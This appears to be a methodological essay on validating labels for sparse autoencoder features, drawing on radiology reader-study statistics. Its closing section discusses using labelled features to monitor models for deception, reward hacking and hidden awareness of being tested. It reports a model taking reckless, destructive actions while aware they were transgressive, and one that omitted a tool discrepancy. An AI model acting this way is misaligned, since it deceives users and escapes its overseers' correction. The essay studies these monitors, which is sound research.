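| Yes | Yes | The label fits these inputs |
| Yes | No | The concept is clear but the label is wrong, or the feature is unreliable |
| Only on the obvious cases | Yes, on those cases | The label is roughly right but its boundary is vague |
| No | No | The concept is too vague to test |

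When the concept is vague, the next step is to write a definition of what to include and exclude, with examples of each, and give it to new raters with new inputs. If agreement rises, the original wording was the problem, and the researchers can score the feature against the clearer concept, as long as they settled the definition before looking at where the feature fires. If agreement stays low, they can narrow the label to the part that people recognise consistently. Raters for the Titanic neuron, for example, might agree about ocean liners but not about "sea travel in the age of steam". The narrower label is easier to test, but it may miss many of the inputs on which the neuron fires, and its precision will show how many.

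## How many raters and how many features

Agreement statistics describe the raters and features in one study. Researchers usually want to make a broader claim, for instance that one labelling method produces better labels than another. That claim should still hold with other raters and other features. The raters are sampled from the people who could have taken part and the features from a dictionary of thousands, and either sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

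Radiology accounts for chance variation in both readers and cases with the multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) design, in which several readers judge many cases under each of the conditions being compared. The statistics were difficult at first because a measure such as AUROC is calculated from a reader's whole set of answers, so a single case has no score of its own. In 1992, Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz addressed this by leaving out one case at a time and recording how much the reader's score changed. This gave every case a number that they could use in an ordinary analysis of variance. In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette instead analysed each reader's overall score and allowed for the correlation between readers who had judged the same cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes planning software that accepts variance estimates from either method. Users can treat readers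 and cases as random samples from larger populations, so that the conclusions extend to both populations.

In its September 2022 guidance on such studies, which it still lists as final, the FDA describes multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) as the typical design. It recommends that companies justify the numbers of readers and cases and report confidence intervals that reflect the variation among both. These recommendations aren't binding. The agency also warns that a few readers from the same clinic may not represent the people who will use the product. A study of labels has the same weakness if all its raters work in the laboratory that invented the method.

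### Why extra features can't replace raters

Suppose raters score the labels that two methods wrote for the same features, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each rater and feature, the researchers subtract one method's score from the other's, and the average of these differences is the result. With *R* raters who each judge all *C* features, a simplified formula for its variance is

variance = (rater variance / *R*) + (feature variance / *C*) + (interaction and noise / *RC*)

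The rater variance measures how much raters differ in the advantage they give to one method. For example, one person may prefer short labels while another doesn't mind wordy ones. A rater's overall harshness cancels in the subtraction. The feature variance arises because each method suits some features better than others. The last term covers a rater's particular reaction to a particular feature, along with carelessness.

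Take 0.004, 0.09 and 0.16 as illustrative values for the three. With one rater and 160 features, the variance is 0.004 + 0.09/160 + 0.16/160, or about 0.0056, and the standard error is its square root, 0.075. The table gives the standard error for other sizes of study:

| | 40 features | 160 features | 1,000 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 rater** | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
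| **2 raters** | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| **5 raters** | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| **10 raters** | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The rater variance is by far the smallest of the three numbers, but only adding raters reduces its effect. With one rater, increasing the number of features from 160 to 10,000 lowers the standard error from 0.075 to 0.063. Keeping the 160 features and using five raters instead lowers it to 0.040. Five raters who judge 40 features give a slightly more precise estimate than one rater who judges 10,000. With only 40 features, however, the standard error cannot fall below 0.047, no matter how many raters there are.

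A study with one rater, like Bricken and colleagues' blinded annotation, can't reveal this problem. Calculating a standard error from the spread between features alone gives 0.040 with 160 features and 0.005 with 10,000. The second figure is less than a twelfth of the true standard error. It would be correct only for a claim about that one rater's judgments, which is sometimes enough, for instance if the same person will always read the labels.

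With these variances, a study needs about eight raters with 160 features, or six with 400, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 at the usual 5% significance level. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study with 17 readers and 500 cases, quotes advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, when the conclusions should apply to new readers and new cases.

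### How much raters really differ

Researchers can estimate the three variances in a pilot study, but a small pilot gives a very imprecise estimate of the variance between raters. With four raters, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate. Planning with a value above the estimate is safer.

A recent study of pathologists gives an idea of the size of the rater variance. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, had four pathologists decide, with and without help from an AI system, whether 120 lung cancers had started in the lung or spread there from elsewhere. With the AI, the accuracy of the two junior pathologists rose by 13 and 16 percentage points, and that of the two senior ones by 5 and 4. The variance of these four gains is about 0.0034. Part of that is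 noise from the particular cases, so the rater variance was probably between 0.002 and 0.0034, close to the value in the worked example.

The average gain was 9.6 points. If the four pathologists were a random sample of their profession, the 95% confidence interval for other pathologists reading the same cases would run from about 0 to 19 points. Cai and colleagues would have reported a gain of nearly 15 points if they had recruited only junior pathologists, and less than 5 if they had recruited only senior ones. Feature-label raters who work with SAEs every day may well differ in a similar way from those recruited online, so a study that includes both groups should report their results separately as well as together.

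### Who judges which features

In a fully crossed design, every rater judges every feature. In a split design, small groups of raters each take their own set of features. A study can also give each feature to a single rater. The table compares the three for six raters who each judge 160 features, using the same variances as before:

| Design | Raters per feature | Features in all | Standard error | Agreement |
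|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 6 | 160 | 0.037 | Measurable among all six |
| Split into three pairs | 2 | 480 | 0.032 | Measurable within each pair |
| One rater per feature | 1 | 960 | 0.030 | Not measurable |

The FDA says that a fully crossed design has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. The same is true here. If the six raters had only 160 features among them, the standard errors would be 0.037, 0.042 and 0.047, in the order of the table. In medicine, cases with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, so this usually decides the choice of design. An SAE has plenty of features, but raters' time is scarce. For the same number of hours, spreading the raters over more features gives a more precise average.

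Researchers who use one rater per feature lose the ability to check the ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this design in their Gated SAE study. The Pythia raters judged 30 features each and the Gemma raters 24 or 48, which adds up to one rating per feature. No two raters saw the same feature, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. If a rater answered "No", the feature may have been meaningless or the rater may have missed the pattern.

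Their confidence interval also treats each person's ratings as independent of one another, although that person's leanings affect all of them. This probably matters little, since accounting for the dependence would widen the interval by about a tenth if 12 different people took part and varied as in the worked example.

If the raters share only some of their features, the study keeps most of the precision and can still measure how well they agree. Each of the six raters could judge the same 40 features and another 120 that nobody else sees. The study would then cover 760 features with a standard error of 0.032. The shared 40 should be a random sample and should be mixed in with the others unmarked, since raters may take more care over features they know are shared.

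### More features or more repeats

Colin and colleagues chose to cover many features with few responses each, which seems to conflict with the advice to add raters. They based that choice on a pilot in which they collected judgments on 80 neurons from DINOv2, then drew smaller samples from the data to see how much the model's average score would vary. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 neurons and all of their trials, and 0.028 with all 80 neurons but only three trials on one image for each.

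The formula supports their choice, because repeating a judgment reduces only the noise in the last term, whereas adding a feature reduces both the last term and the feature variance term. Neither reduces the rater variance term, and the pilot didn't test the number of raters. Colin and colleagues could ignore that term because their main analysis included 377 people, and a rater variance of 0.004 divided by 377 is about 0.00001. A laboratory with three raters will often gain more from a fourth rater than from another thousand features.

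The pilot understates the error of its larger samples because they all came from the same 80 neurons. With 60 neurons, the standard deviation was only 0.006, but any 60 of the 80 will resemble the full set. The results for 10 and 30 neurons suggest that the error for the model's neurons in general would be about 0.013 with a sample of 60. This strengthens the case for more features, since repeated trials on the same 80 neurons can't show what the others are like.

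The advice reverses when a claim is about one particular label. Other features are then irrelevant, and the cases are the inputs on which people judge whether the concept is present. The same reasoning applies to these inputs as to features, so the study needs both several raters and many inputs.

### Order, washout and practice

A rater who judges a feature twice, once with each method's label, may remember the examples or repeat the first answer. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) planned for this in *Visualizing the Invisible*. Six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the same 100 mammogram cases in greyscale, in a colour version produced by a neural network, and with the two side by side. They read one version per session, with four weeks between sessions (a washout period), and each radiologist had a separate random order of cases in each session.

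The order of the three versions matters as well, since people improve with practice. Ye and colleagues used a Latin square, in which each version comes first, second and third equally often:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 1** | Greyscale | Colour | Side by side |
| **Order 2** | Colour | Side by side | Greyscale |
| **Order 3** | Side by side | Greyscale | Colour |

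These orders balance the position of each version but not which version comes just before it. Colour directly follows greyscale in two of the orders, but greyscale never directly follows colour. The team had six readers, so it could have balanced both by giving each reader a different one of the six possible orders.

The study is a better example of how to run sessions than of how to report them. The results table covers only 48 of the 100 cases and has five rows for individual readers, although six readers and three versions should give 18. The statistical model accounted for differences in the radiologists' accuracy, but not for differences in how much colour helped them. Variation in how much colour helped is the rater variance in the formula above, so the p-value of 0.052 for better specificity with colour may be too low.

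With two conditions, counterbalancing is simpler. In Cai and colleagues' study, one junior and one senior pathologist read the cases without AI first, the other two read them with AI first, and everyone switched after four weeks. A study of two labelling methods could use a similar design, with each rater seeing half of the features with the first method's labels and half with the second's, then the reverse a month later.

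The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks and asks for supporting data from anyone who wants a shorter one. The right gap for text may be different. Most of the radiologists in the 1994 mammogram study didn't notice that they were reading the same films again after five months, but a passage about a pilot ramming a bomber could stay in memory longer. Researchers can ask raters at the end whether they recognised anything. They can also avoid the problem by giving the two labels for each feature to different raters. This removes the four-week wait but loses some precision, because the two scores come from different people.

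A different design suits studies of whether a label helps at all. The rater predicts the feature's behaviour from examples, then sees the label and immediately predicts again. Radiologists do the same when they read a scan first without the software's marks and then with them. This design needs no washout period, but the order can't be counterbalanced, because raters can't forget a label they have just read. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the second look, and a control group given a mismatched label would show how much.

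Raters need practice before the first session. The FDA advises training readers on a representative set of normal and abnormal cases that the test doesn't include. For labels, the practice set should contain clear matches, clear mismatches and some borderline features, and the researchers should discuss the answers with the raters afterwards. Those features then have to stay out of the study, because the raters know what the researchers think of them.

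Long sessions cause errors too. Rating two labels for each of 160 features takes 320 judgments, or more than five hours at a minute each, so the work has to be spread over several days. Because the order is random, researchers can check for fatigue by comparing the first and last quarters of each session. If raters approve 60% of labels at the start and 75% at the end, they have probably stopped reading closely.

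### When the concept is rare

A rater who checks silent inputs for missed instances of a concept may read a hundred passages without finding one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes their experiment, an artificial version of airport baggage screening. When the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold.

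Training doesn't remove the effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 test mammograms into the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers during normal work, with a miss rate as high as 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The comparison is imperfect because the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and may have tried harder.

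People who rarely find a target start to answer "no" more quickly out of habit, which may explain some of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to drifting attention. They compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% of trials with people searching for targets that appeared in 50%. If they are right, short sessions and frequent breaks should also help people who rate text, though the experiment used visual search.

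When raters overlook the concept in inputs where the feature is silent, the feature looks more sensitive than it is. In the earlier example of a feature that fires on 900 of the 9,900 inputs with the concept, raters checked 10,000 random silent inputs, of which 90 contained the concept. Raters who overlooked 30% of these would find only 63. Scaling up from 63 gives an estimate of about 6,300 inputs that the feature missed, instead of 9,000, and raises its estimated sensitivity from 9.1% to 12.5%.

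Researchers often avoid the tedium by enriching the rating set so that the concept appears in perhaps half of the inputs. Raters then find a larger share of the instances, but they may also accept more doubtful ones. The FDA calls this distortion context bias. Because of it, an error rate measured on a balanced set can't be used to correct judgments of random text, where raters will miss more instances and probably raise fewer false alarms. A comparison between two labelling methods is less affected, as long as the concept is equally common in both sets of inputs. If one method's set contains more positives, its raters may become more lenient.

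Medical researchers differ on what to tell readers about enrichment. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases, and the researchers told readers that the two groups were about equal so that a wrong guess about prevalence wouldn't distort their thresholds. Ye and colleagues told readers only that suspicious cases were more common than usual. The second approach fits the earlier advice to hide the share of active inputs from people who judge labels.

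The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the manipulations Wolfe and colleagues tried in a later study increased the detection of rare targets. They inserted occasional bursts of trials with many targets and gave feedback on the answers. These bursts also increased false alarms, which is a serious drawback when a concept is rare. The guided sampling described earlier is usually better, because raters then see the concept more often.

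When raters have to read random text, researchers can measure how much they miss by planting inputs known to contain the concept. If raters find 70 of 100 planted instances and 63 real ones, dividing 63 by 0.7 gives an estimated 90 real instances. The planted instances must be about as hard to spot as the real ones. Raters would find nearly all textbook examples, so the correction would be too small.

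## Language models as raters

People cannot rate every label in a large dictionary. At five minutes per feature, one rater would need about 83,000 hours for a million features, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. Dividing the work among many paid raters would be expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues spent $2.16 per label even after reducing their costs, and at that rate a million labels would cost over $2 million. Language models therefore write most labels and also score them. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of one automated score at $588 per 100,000 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer.

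### How models score labels

Language models commonly score labels using one of three tasks. In detection, the model is given a label and a set of passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are also marked, and the model predicts whether the feature activates on those tokens. In simulation, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Detection costs the least, and simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two.

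To check these scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages, on a four-point scale. The human ratings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations are modest, partly because the people could compare each label with the marked tokens, while the models were making predictions.

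A scorer can also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features. The software that builds the test marks an average of 3.6 tokens in silent passages and 1.9 in active ones. Given how many marks the silent passages have, a rule that only counts marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and silent passages) of 0.969. The language models, which read the labels, reached 0.838.

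The models don't seem to have used this clue. Their answers did not follow the number of marks, and when Chen removed the clue and retested one model, its average score stayed about the same. Published rankings of SAEs may therefore be sound. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. A control with shuffled labels is more informative. Labels clearly mattered in one such test, which used passages cut at random positions. The scorer's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it read the right labels and 0.013 when it read shuffled ones.

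### The intruder study

In the most encouraging comparison between people and models, Paulo and Belrose asked both to find the intruder among five passages. They trained four SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. In each question, four passages activated the feature being tested, and the intruder activated other features. The four active passages came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones. Highlights marked the activating tokens in those four passages and random tokens in the intruder.

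The two researchers answered usually 10 to 20 questions for each of 56 features. They averaged 65% accuracy, against 20% for guessing, and 78% on the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions per feature, and the Spearman correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.85. On a set of 40 features with three to five questions each, the correlation between the two researchers' scores was 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's.

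Using the researchers as raters matters less here than in a study that asks for opinions, but it still limits the result. Both raters knew SAEs well and may have tried harder than hired raters would. They also saw each feature many times and could learn it with practice, though they mixed the features to reduce this effect. Claude started afresh with every question. Paulo and Belrose find it reassuring that people mostly scored higher than Claude, because this suggests that Claude was not using patterns too convoluted for people to see, but practice may account for some of the gap.

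The correlations are uncertain because the samples are small. With 56 features, the 95% confidence interval for 0.85 runs from about 0.75 to 0.91, and with 40 features the interval for 0.69 runs from 0.48 to 0.82. The correlation of 0.87 between the two people is surprisingly high for so few questions. If each had answered a different set, chance alone would normally have lowered the correlation well below that. They probably answered the same questions, or else most of the 40 features were very clear or very obscure.

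The larger models also agreed slightly more with each other (correlations of 0.85 to 0.91) than with the human raters (0.77 to 0.84). The models answered 100 questions per feature in this comparison, so their scores contained less noise than the human scores, and the gap does not necessarily mean that the models share errors. If the human scores had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across features, which fits the reported shares, noise would have limited even a perfect model's correlation with them to about 0.9.

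### How 97% agreement fits with a correlation of 0.74

Later studies often validate a model against a few people and then rely on the model alone. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score the features of several kinds of SAE. Three annotators repeated the procedure for 30 features, writing their own labels and then predicting which of 15 new passages would activate each feature. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and model scores for each feature averaged 0.74.

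The match rate and the correlation can both be right because they measure different things. Most predictions are easy, and these raise the match rate. For example, anyone can see that a passage about mortgage lending won't activate a feature that fires on words for round shapes. The correlation measures whether people and the model agree on which features score higher, and easy passages don't help show this. Features in this study scored around 0.92 on average, so they differed from one another by only a prediction or two.

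A mismatch of 2.7% in 450 predictions is about 12 disagreements. Each one moves the human and model scores for that feature apart by 1/15, or 6.7 points. If the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features and the scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is less than the 6.7 points from one prediction, the correlation is 0.74. When features score this close together, a few disagreements can change their ranking.

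The match rate therefore supports using GPT-5-mini to decide whether a passage fits a label, but less so for fine comparisons between SAEs. The new SAE and its baseline had average scores of 0.9239 and 0.9208, and a study of 30 features is too small to show whether people would see that difference. Jin and colleagues also rescored the features with GPT-5 and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with the original scores, but the two models come from the same company and may well make similar mistakes.

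Liu and colleagues had better results with the plausibility ratings described earlier. Their system's scores had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with their two annotators' ratings, again on a deliberately varied set of features. A second language model rejudged hypotheses about 250 features and made the same pass-or-fail decision as the first for 87% of one type of hypothesis and 80% of the other. At those rates, switching models would change the verdict on more than 100,000 features in a dictionary of a million.

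### Two blinded studies with model raters

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to make pictures showing what a vision feature responds to. MACO adjusts an image's pixels directly, DiffExplainer adjusts the prompt of an image generator, and EnergyDPS, the paper's own method, steers an image generator with the feature's activation. Four people and two language models saw grids of four pictures for 100 features, without being told the method. They described what the pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

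| Method | The four people | Their plain average | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77, 1.97, 1.02, 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77, 1.85, 2.24, 1.31 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90, 2.31, 3.57, 2.73 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters put EnergyDPS first, but they split over second place, with three people and Gemini preferring MACO. The people differed far more than the two models did. Their ratings of MACO span 1.75 points, against 0.48 for the models. A study with one human rater could have found EnergyDPS ahead of MACO by anywhere from 0.13 to 2.55 points. The paper's main table gives human averages of 1.92, 1.95 and 2.92, which differ from the unweighted averages above and reverse the order of the two methods behind EnergyDPS. Perhaps the table's averages are weighted because the raters judged different numbers of grids.

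The study is better evidence about pictures than about labels, since nobody had to predict a feature's behaviour. The blinding was probably also weak, because Zhou and colleagues describe artefacts that methods like MACO leave in an image, and a rater could learn to recognise these within a few grids. The rubric also rewards "visually informative images", which favours a method designed to produce natural-looking ones.

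*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o instead of human raters. Each model rated 75 features for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. For each feature, the models saw 15 top-activating passages labeled with an anonymous code. Features from a standard SAE averaged 3.59, those from a compressed version 3.72, and those from a much more compressed version 2.83. The two models' ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.74.

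The drop for the most compressed version is large enough to take seriously. The other two are "statistically indistinguishable", but with only 25 features each, the difference could be anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.7 points. The models also named a concept for all 25 features of the standard SAE, but this means little because no control features were mixed in.

### Scores close to chance

Automated scores can also be suspiciously low. In 2026 a forum user used three methods to label 40 random features of the language model Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them by detection and fuzzing. All three methods averaged close to chance. By a measure of text similarity, about 40% of the labels were closer to passages that did not activate the feature than to passages that did.

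The experimenter blamed the choice of passages. The standard labels came from each feature's five strongest examples, and the test used the sixth to the fifteenth. One label concerned Redbubble, a site that sells printed goods, but the feature's fourth example seemed to come from a honey shop, and later ones included software release notes and the biography of an Indian bandit. The choice of passages may partly explain the result. But the fifteen strongest examples are all near the top of the range, where other studies find labels most reliable, so the test itself may also have been at fault. The experiment included no labels known to be correct, so it can't show whether the scorer would have recognised a good one.

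### Whether models can replace people

One argument for replacing human raters with language models is that prediction tasks can be scored against the feature's recorded activations, without a human opinion. If a model can use the label to predict correctly which passages activate the feature, the label carries information. Chiaburu and colleagues found that their automated pipeline described two vision features and predicted their activations better than human participants did. This is a good argument if only other models will use the label. If people will use it, the study also has to show that people can make the same predictions. The argument does not apply to marking, where the model's own judgment would become the reference standard.

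Another argument for replacing human raters with models is that models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The intruder study supports this, but agreement seems to depend on how objective the question is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability? (2026)* evaluated explanations of larger parts of a network and found a kappa between people and models of 0.86 on whether an explanation got the task right, but only 0.48 on whether a plan to validate the explanation was sound. People also agreed with each other less on the second question. Whether a label is too broad or too vague is probably also one of the less objective questions.

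A model's agreement with people has to extend beyond the features that were checked, and the checks described here covered between 30 and 100 features. A model might be reliable on single-word features and poor on abstract ones. Having one model both write and judge the labels is especially risky, because a misreading of the examples that produces a wrong label also supports its score. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o described each feature and scored its interpretability in response to the same prompt. Using a different model as the judge helps, but the check is still not fully independent, because models learn from overlapping text and the second may accept the first's wrong label.

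Blinding is also harder with model raters. Researchers can remove the name of the labelling method, but a label's wording may still reveal it. One model might begin every label in the same way or list more examples than another, and a judge from the same model family could then favour that style. Rewriting all the labels in one format would remove some of these clues, but it could change a label's meaning. Researchers can also run the guessing test used for human raters and ask the model which method produced each label. A model that can't identify the method may still respond to the style, and comparing its ratings of the same label in two wordings could show whether it does.

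Finally, advocates may hope that errors average out over many ratings. Random errors do, but shared ones don't. Mendoza-Smith called each model three times per feature at temperature 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so the repeats could add little. If the errors of *m* calls each have variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

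σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*]

With ρ = 0.9, three calls reduce the variance by only 7%, and even a thousand calls can't reduce it by more than 10%. Averaging more calls doesn't reduce a consistent bias at all. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) gives an example from software engineering, where three language models and several people judged explanations of program failures. All three models were more lenient than the people. The models judged about 90% of the explanations brief enough, compared with 58% for the people. Adding a fourth model of the same kind would have made the result look more certain without bringing it closer to the people's judgments.

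### Correcting a model with a human sample

A model that is biased but informative can still save most of the human work. It rates every label, blinded people rate a random subset, and the researchers use the subset to estimate and remove the model's bias. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For an average, the estimate is

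average model rating of all labels + average of (human rating − model rating) in the subset

Suppose a model judges 10,000 labels and accepts 78% of them. People who can't see the model's verdicts judge 400 labels drawn at random:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Model accepts** | 270 | 50 |
| **Model rejects** | 10 | 70 |

In the subset the model accepted 320 labels (80%) and the people 280 (70%), so the model is too lenient by 10 points. The corrected estimate is 78 − 10, or 68%. Its variance is approximately

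(variance of the model's ratings / 10,000) + (variance of the differences / 400)

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 72%. The human ratings alone would give 70%, with an interval of 65.5% to 74.5%. The combined estimate is lower because the subset happened to contain slightly more labels that the model likes than the full set does. The model's ratings alone would give 78%, give or take 0.8 points, which is very precise and badly wrong.

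In a follow-up, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic let the data decide how much weight the model gets. The estimate becomes

human average + λ × (model's average over all labels − model's average in the subset)

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 ignores the model. Here, a λ of about 0.69 minimises the variance, giving an estimate of 68.6% and making 400 human ratings as informative as about 640. If the model were useless, λ would fall to about zero and the researchers would lose almost no precision.

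The saving in human ratings depends on the correlation *r* between human and model ratings. When the model rates far more labels than people do, each human rating is worth 1 / (1 − *r*²) ratings. A correlation of 0.74, as in the study by Jin and colleagues, would make 100 human ratings worth about 220, and a correlation of 0.85 would make them worth about 360. These savings are useful but much smaller than one might expect from a match rate of 97%.

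The subset that people rate has to be random, because verification bias returns if they check only the labels that the model accepts. Researchers can still check some labels more often than others if they weight the ratings, as in the guided sampling described earlier. Zrnic and Candès later developed this idea by directing human effort to the cases where the model is least certain. A comparison of two labelling methods needs a human-rated subset for each method, because a model may be too lenient by 15 points with labels in its own style and by 5 points with the others.

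The method corrects the model's ratings towards the human ratings, so any error that the human raters share will remain. The simple interval above also leaves out differences between raters, and several people should judge the subset for the reasons given in the previous section. Human work does not have to grow with the size of the dictionary, since 400 human ratings estimate the average nearly as precisely for ten million labels as for 10,000. After the correction, the researchers know that about 68% of the labels are acceptable, but for any label outside the subset they still have only the model's rating.

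## What a safety claim needs from a label

Judging a labelling method takes only the average accuracy of its labels, but a safety claim usually rests on a few particular ones, such as "deception" or "awareness of being tested". A label like this can support at least four kinds of claim, and a different error would undermine each:

| Claim | What would make it false | Rating study that could reveal it |
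|---|---|---|
| The feature fired, so the model deceived someone | Low precision | Raters judge a random sample of transcripts on which the feature fired, mixed with others |
| The feature stayed silent, so the model did not deceive anyone | Low sensitivity | Raters judge a random sample of silent transcripts, plus known cases of deception |
| Suppressing the feature removes deception | No causal effect, or an effect that comes from damaging the model | Raters compare outputs with the feature suppressed, with a random feature suppressed, and with no change |
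| A monitor built on the feature will catch future cases | Poor transfer | Raters judge cases from new tasks and newer models, collected after the monitor was fixed |

In all four studies, the raters should not know whether the feature fired or which intervention the researchers made.

### The topic and the act

A feature labelled "deception" might fire when a model reads about fraud, when it writes dialogue for a liar, or when it misleads a user. The label fits all three, but only the third case supports the claim that the model deceived someone. Raters therefore need a definition of the behaviour and enough of the transcript to see what the model had been told.

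Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem when they used their tool for translating activations into English to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. As a control, they ran the tool on 50 coding transcripts from ordinary use. The tool flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Even with the whole transcript, the act can be hard to classify. In another of their cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, and didn't mention that the tool had disagreed. The translated activations referred to deception, but only when the model gave the answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Raters could reasonably count this as a hit or a false alarm, and the feature's precision would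 depend on which they chose.

A label is also harder to rely on when the behavior it describes is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million responses are deceptive, and a feature fires on 60% of these and 0.1% of the honest ones. It would produce 600 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so an alarm is a reason to investigate a response but doesn't establish that it is deceptive.

### Labels in developers' own assessments

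Anthropic's "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. It supported the labels with examples and with interventions, such as turning up a feature for sycophantic praise, which made the model flatter the user. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

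This kind of evidence later appeared in system cards, where developers report their tests of a new model. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested and found that the model misbehaved more often in some tests. A research team leader's talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, opens with this work as an influential case study.

In 2026, labelled features also helped with monitoring Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, from a set of third-party notes on the system card, an automated pipeline picked out SAE features for concepts such as reward hacking (cheating on how a task is scored), deception and distress, and used them on samples of training transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same notes, lists labels including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It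 describes using gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, to find the causally important ones. That is evidence for the third claim in the table, but a feature can contribute a great deal to an output and still have the wrong label.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". A claim like this depends on when a feature fires as well as on its label. A feature for wrongdoing that fires before the model acts may have played a part in the decision, but if it fires only afterwards, the model may be reacting to what it has just written.

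Some of the published cases describe checks that don't depend on a label or a readout being right. In the rigged-tool case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the influence of SAE features on the answer and found that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool. In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Russian appeared in the readouts long before the reply began, which suggested that the training data might contain translated prompts with untranslated answers. The team looked for such data and found it. Each check supports the explanation of one incident but doesn't establish how often the same kind of readout is right.

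### Reassurance from silence

A silent feature is reassuring only if it would probably have fired had the behaviour been there. This can be written as

odds of deception after silence = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For a rare behaviour, specificity is usually close to 1, so how much a feature's silence lowers the odds of the behaviour depends almost entirely on sensitivity. In the example above, 400 of the 998,401 silent responses are deceptive, or about 1 in 2,500. That makes the silent responses 99.96% honest, compared with 99.9% of all responses. If the sensitivity were 9%, as in the earlier example of a feature that misses most instances, silence would lower the odds of deception by only about 9%. Top-activating examples don't reveal this difference between the two features, because they include only inputs on which the feature fired.

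Developers do treat a lack of detections as evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, also from the notes on Mythos Preview, reports that an analysis of the model's internals found that the model privately suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it believed it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. That reasoning depends on how many cases the analysis missed.

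The notes also break the results down by turn, which allows a rough estimate:

| Result for the turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness detected | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Internal signs only | 6.5% |
| The model mentioned it, with no internal signs | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

In 1.1% of turns, the model's output showed that it suspected a test. These turns can serve as known cases, and the internal analysis detected only about 27% of them (0.3/1.1). If it missed unspoken suspicion at the same rate and raised no false alarms, unspoken suspicion would be present in about 24% of turns, not 6.5%. The 24% figure is only illustrative, because unspoken suspicion may be easier or harder to detect than spoken suspicion, and some of the ambiguous turns may be real cases.

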